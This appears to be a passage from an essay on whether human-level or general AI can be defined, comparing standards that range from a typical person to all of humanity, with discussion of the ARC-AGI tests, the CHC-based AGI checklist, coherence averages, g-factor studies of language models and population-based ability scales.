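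People often add that we would understand such machines as little as chimpanzees understand us. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky gave the example of showing someone from 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. But we could explain it to a bright person from 1517, perhaps in an afternoon, whereas a chimpanzee would not understand it even after a lifetime of study.

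The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes roughly this objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, where he calls the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans a "zero-to-one" difference. Chimpanzees, unlike us, have no theories and almost no technology that builds on earlier technology. Nobody can repeat the step from having no physics to predicting where the planets will be, because those predictions can now get only a little better. Vinding adds that this step took place between early humans and us, mostly through culture, and not when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

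Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything. Humans can think abstractly and already know a lot about minds in general, so he thinks we should be able to understand much about minds more capable than ours. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a computer built around a star. We could not follow its thoughts, but we can use physics to work out how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star.

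Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that this can't be so, because people are "universal explainers" and technology can supply whatever speed and memory they lack. If we are supposed to lack something else, he thinks the claim amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he also rejects.

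The obvious reply is that being able to do something in principle does not mean being able to do it in time. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all computers are equally capable because each could in theory run any program. Real computers differ widely in speed and memory, and none has the unlimited memory that the theory requires. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel also doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains as easily as Deutsch suggests.

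Yudkowsky had given a more vivid version of this reply. Some people, he argued, will probably never understand linear algebra. If they were immortal and never got bored, they could follow written instructions to simulate von Neumann's brain on an endless paper tape, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra. He thought that even an immortal mouse would count as universal in this sense. Simulating one second of von Neumann's thinking would also take about three million years, if a brain performs 100 trillion simple operations a second and a person with a pencil does one.

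Deutsch can answer that people don't have to work by hand, but when a computer does nearly all the work, it is less clear that the person understands the result. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half, and the reader would probably still not understand it. Human mathematicians may well find a shorter version they can follow, as Deutsch would expect, but by then machines will be working on other problems.

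Vinding and Hanson are right that we would not be in the position of goldfish, but understanding a rival in general terms doesn't stop it from winning. People watching AlphaGo could predict that it would win but not which moves it would make. Vinding's own essay contains an even clearer example, from chess. He cites estimates that a perfect player would have a rating of around 3600, only about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's best, and takes this as a sign that the best humans are not far below the limit. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would still score fewer than two points in every hundred games against such a player, even though he would understand the rules, the aim of the game, and probably many of the moves once he had seen them.

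One side can also overwhelm another because of what it has and knows, without any zero-to-one difference between them. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had thousands of followers with him, and within a few years Spain controlled much of his empire. The Incas had language, engineering and a large state, and they were as capable of abstract thought as the Spanish. But Pizarro had steel, horses and allies among the Incas' enemies, and he arrived during an epidemic and just after a civil war.

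The species baseline counts against the claim that machines will be incomprehensible to us. It groups all humans together because nearly all of us can learn to reason about almost any subject. Chimpanzees can't do this, and the same ability would let us understand a good deal about a superior machine. The more modest claim, that machines could leave us with very little say in what happens, depends on how fast machines can think, how many copies can run and what people allow them to control, not on the comparison with chimpanzees.

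## Which humans definitions of AGI use as the standard

Saying that a machine has reached human level means comparing it with some human, but people who define AGI rarely say which one. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help or effort each side is allowed.

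Definitions of AGI compare machines with humans ranging from a typical person to all of humanity. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle competitions for AI, tests machines on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. *Levels of AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2023) uses percentiles of skilled adults, and OpenAI's charter uses human performance at paid work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and compares it with Nobel Prize winners. Hassabis has proposed a test based on something only Einstein has done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describes a machine that outthinks all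 of humanity combined.

| The human standard | Where it comes from | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A typical person | ARC Prize | Learn new skills as efficiently as people do |
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Match that adult's range and level of mental ability |
| Skilled adults | *Levels of AGI* | Reach at least their 50th percentile on a wide range of mental tasks ("Competent AGI"), with higher levels at the 90th and 99th |
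| Paid workers | OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
| The best experts | Amodei | Be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| A genius | Hassabis | Rediscover general relativity |
| Humanity as a whole | Bostrom | Greatly exceed everyone's combined intellect |

A definition of AGI can leave unclear which humans are the standard. Hassabis, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, says that AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". If "humans" means a typical human, a machine can be bad at chess and still qualify, but if it means all humans together, the machine has to play chess like Magnus Carlsen, compose like Beethoven and do physics like Einstein, and no one person has ever done all three.

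### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the CHC model of human abilities into a checklist for machines. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist on the team, helped develop the CHC model. The checklist has ten domains worth 10 percent each. A machine that can do everything on it scores 100 percent and counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
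| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
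| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got the checklist's maximum score in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, a deficit Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Users work around this by pasting whole documents into the conversation or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

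Few well-educated adults would score 100 percent. The sample questions cover topics such as the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent stands for someone who has mastered all the areas, not for anyone with a degree. Very few people are good at everything, even though mental abilities tend to be correlated. If ten abilities are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above average at all ten.

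The checklist identified the most obvious thing missing from GPT-5, the ability to store memories, even though the CHC model it draws on is a list of ways people differ. That ability was on the list because healthy people differ in how well they store memories, so psychologists had already named it. Henry Molaison's IQ didn't fall when he lost this ability, but he would have lost up to ten points on the checklist.

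But the checklist works partly because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't limit it to abilities that vary between people. The question about the glass bottle, for example, would be useless for ranking adults. If machines lack some other ability that every healthy person has, it will be on the list only if somebody thinks to add it. The weights can't come from data on human differences either. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable.

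A human test may also measure something different in a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that solving IQ puzzles at best correlates with a wider ability in a single species, humans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. The model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s, yet it did so badly at a set of simple puzzle games that OpenAI's staff were baffled. We could safely assume that a person who had solved the conjecture would manage the games.

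Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores, because a high score in one domain then makes up for a zero in another. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

average = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here the *s* values are the domain scores, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count more. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another gets 50 when *p* is 1, 30 as *p* approaches 0, and 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5's from 58 percent (the total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24 percent.

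The idea is sound, since a brilliant assistant who forgets everything overnight is not close to being a good one. The number 24 is less reliable. A zero in any domain would make the stricter averages zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the size of that number. If GPT-5 had scored 1 percent for memory storage instead of zero, its average at *p* = 0 would have been about 39 instead of 16, although users would not have noticed the change in its memory.

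### Puzzles that ordinary people can solve

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player also has to work out the goal.

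This standard is the closest of those in use to the species baseline, because the puzzles depend on abilities that people share and hardly at all on education. According to The Decoder, Chollet reasons that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, AGI should not need special help with it either. Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar ability, working out an unstated rule from feedback, but it makes up only 1 percent of their total.

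Machines quickly caught up with humans on the ARC-AGI tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 24 percent as the best score in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner reached 91.25 percent. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1 percent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, and on 96 percent of the levels it needed fewer moves than the median person tested. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open model that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access.

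The two near-perfect Astra scores come from a set-up that preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next, as well as its notes. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent that way and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent, both below the 81.2 percent of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the test. That seems fair, because people also keep their train of thought between moves and would play worse if they had to start each move with only a page of notes.

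It is less clear which people the machines have caught up with. ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-2 on about 400 members of the public. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the average person solved only about 60 percent. So the claim that humans can solve every puzzle is true of the group but not of a typical member, and a machine that scores 91 percent is well above the average person. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but this need not mean that any one person could solve them all.

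ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that humans can learn, so a perfect score on one of its tests doesn't make a machine AGI. The foundation treats each test as a measure of the remaining gap between machines and humans, and replaces it once machines do well. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether machines can come up with new ideas. Ordinary people do this in a small way whenever they mend something with a tool made for another purpose. But if the new tasks need ideas that most people would never have, the test's standard will have shifted from the typical person toward someone like Einstein.

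Researchers could also test chimpanzees on the games, since some, such as Ayumu, have learned to use touch screens. If the chimpanzees failed, that would be good evidence that the games depend on something that sets humans apart from other primates.

### Ordinary people or Einstein

In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. They see no sharp line between general intelligence and the lack of it, but consider humans a clear example of it and a pocket calculator a clear example of its absence. They argue that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that by the same standard we already have more evidence of general intelligence in language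 models than we ask of any individual person.

No human is an expert in everything, so it would be unfair to require that of a machine before calling it general. But the four do not stick to the ordinary human they start from. Their working definition of AGI is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that need a body, the four call this an anthropocentric bias, but as Daniel Story pointed out in the comments at Daily Nous, their own definition was already anthropocentric. They also mention Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. His example answers the objection about movement, but not objections about memory or autonomy, because Hawking could remember the previous week and decide for himself what to work on.

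They dismiss the objection that models don't set their own goals by comparing models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. An oracle might well be intelligent, but it is odd to compare one with an ordinary person.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a deeper problem in the same comments. We can tell at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if we knew that people had been working hard on imitation fruit. Similarly, a conversation is better evidence of intelligence when we know that the speaker is human. Maudlin's reason is that a human probably produces the answers in much the way we do. There is also a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on how the answers are produced. Someone who can talk sensibly about their job can nearly always find their way home and remember the conversation the next day, because those abilities go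 together in humans, though they did not in GPT-5. We can hold machines and people to the same standard and still need more evidence about machines, because each piece of that evidence is weaker.

At the other extreme, Hassabis has suggested training an AI only on what people knew before Einstein discovered general relativity and seeing whether it comes up with the theory. This test is attractive because physicists know the right answer and a machine that passed could not have copied it. In practice, it would be hard to keep every trace of later physics out of the training text. Far less text also survives from before 1915 than today's models learn from, so a failure might only show that the model had too little to learn from.

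An AI that rediscovered general relativity would be astonishing, but failing to do so would be almost no evidence that an AI lacks general intelligence. Marcel Grossmann knew the mathematics better than Einstein did and had not found the theory. If general intelligence required rediscovering general relativity, hardly any human would have it, and the term would no longer describe what separates humans from chimpanzees.

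### Strange minds and savant machines

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks machines may never pass through a humanlike stage, though all these standards assume they will. She calls today's chatbots "savant" systems because they far exceed people at some things and fall short at others. To behave just like a normal human, they would have to get worse at many tasks and better at the rest. Anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning that superintelligence is near could therefore fail to notice its approach.

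Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree but prefer the term "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people dislike the word "savant". A strange intelligence can make mistakes that few humans would, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that one such mistake doesn't disprove general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't disprove ours. By the same reasoning, one brilliant result doesn't prove general intelligence.

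They also think that any single score for intelligence depends on arbitrary weights. For example, GPT-5 scored 58 percent by one method of averaging the same ten results and 24 percent by another. Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead. Weights matter when each side is better at something, as with GPT-5 and a well-educated adult.

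Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard for AGI, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. Apes would be a good standard for some purposes, such as designing a robot to find food in a forest. But most people who ask about AGI want to know when machines will be able to do what humans do, such as run a laboratory or a company, and that requires a human standard. This practical reason for choosing humans does not imply that general intelligence is our particular mix of strengths.

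Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues go further and deny that humans are general at all. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Yampolskiy had already argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that human-level AI and AGI are different. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. When a customer finds that it can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number, the company replies that most people can't do those things either.

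Yampolskiy also quotes LeCun's example of something no human could learn. If a surgeon cut the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve and rejoined them in random order, LeCun thinks the child would never see as well as other children, because the visual parts of the brain rely on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the picture. A simple artificial network that connects every input to every unit in the next layer learns equally well from normal and scrambled pictures, because it makes no assumption about which points are neighbours. But it needs more examples than a brain-like network to learn from normal pictures, so the assumption that makes human vision less general also makes it better suited to the world we live in.

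These examples show that humans are not universal, but they don't count against the weaker claim that we are much more general than chimpanzees. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo humans at anything important that we do, and could also do useful things that we can't. The emphasis on learning is an improvement because researchers can measure how fast a system learns a new task, but they can't test it on every task. The new definition still uses humans as a standard, so somebody would have to decide whether a machine must beat a typical human learner or the fastest one, and which tasks are important.

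### A g factor among machines

Researchers can compare machines with each other instead of with people, as psychologists compare people with each other. Krakauer collected test results for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight of the tests had enough data to calculate all 28 correlations between them. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.82. In the 19 models with results on all five of the main tests, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance, far more than g does in humans. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66 percent.

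Much of this common factor could simply reflect progress, since newer models do better at everything. A school that tested five-year-olds and ten-year-olds together would also find a huge common factor, because the older children do better at everything. Spearman adjusted his examination results for age for this reason. Krakauer removed part of the problem by analysing models from different periods separately. The factor accounted for 92 percent of the variance in eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent in four models released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. That may be right, but four models are too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges.

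Ilić and Gignac concluded that the common factor in language models looks more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that models can beat unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

A g factor for machines, like the human one, is derived from differences among those tested, so it misses what they have in common. When Hendrycks and colleagues published their checklist, the leading models all scored close to zero for storing new memories, so a factor analysis could not have revealed what they most obviously lacked. Krakauer's scale also leaves out humans. It runs from zero for the weakest model in the sample to 100 for the strongest, so GPT-4's score of 58 doesn't show whether it was cleverer than a person.

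### Measuring machines against everyone

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would rather not pick a single human at all. They complain that the "human level" in AI research often comes from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They propose to rate each test question by the share of the whole world's population who could answer it:

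level = −log(share who would succeed), in a base *B*

If *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. Romero and colleagues use 18 such scales for different abilities and kinds of knowledge, and estimate *B* for each so that a level means the same thing on every scale.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from existing results, such as those of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They describe the test-takers to a language model, which estimates how the whole world would do, allowing for age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. With a base of 10, a question that 60 percent of the pupils can answer is at level 0.22, but if only 20 percent of the world's people could answer it, it belongs at level 0.70.

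To check the method, Romero and colleagues had the language model predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, and with the best instructions the errors were small. This is encouraging, but the subgroups come from people who took the tests, so it doesn't show that a language model can predict how a 70-year-old farmer who never went to school would do. After the adjustment, the researchers find that AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

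Reporting where a machine stands among all humans is more honest than calling it "human-level", because readers can then choose their own standard. But anything that everybody can do is at level 0 on the scale, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, however hard it is for a machine. Romero and colleagues also used only text questions, so their scales leave out seeing, hearing and moving about, which nearly everyone can do.

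### One system, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Among rival definitions of AGI, only a definition based on performing tasks supported the claim. The comparison with a well-educated adult makes the claim sound stronger than it is, because that comparison comes from a demanding definition that covers all ten domains, while the claim covers only "many tasks".

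The same thing happens with GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of December 2026. Compared with a typical person facing an unfamiliar game, it does extremely well if it can keep its reasoning between moves, and much less well if it has only its notes. Whether it matches a well-educated adult depends on long-term memory. Keeping track of one game doesn't show that the model could remember it next month, and Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the set-up that preserves its reasoning as a contortion. If the model still can't store new experiences permanently, it can score at most 90 percent on their checklist.

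The best experts are an easier standard for GPT-6.2 Astra to meet in at least one field, mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had already solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about fifty years. But Amodei's standard covers most fields, and success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in biology, where experiments take time. GPT-6.2 Astra can't take Hassabis's test, because its training text includes many explanations of general relativity. It also falls well short of humanity as a whole, which still does most of the world's research.
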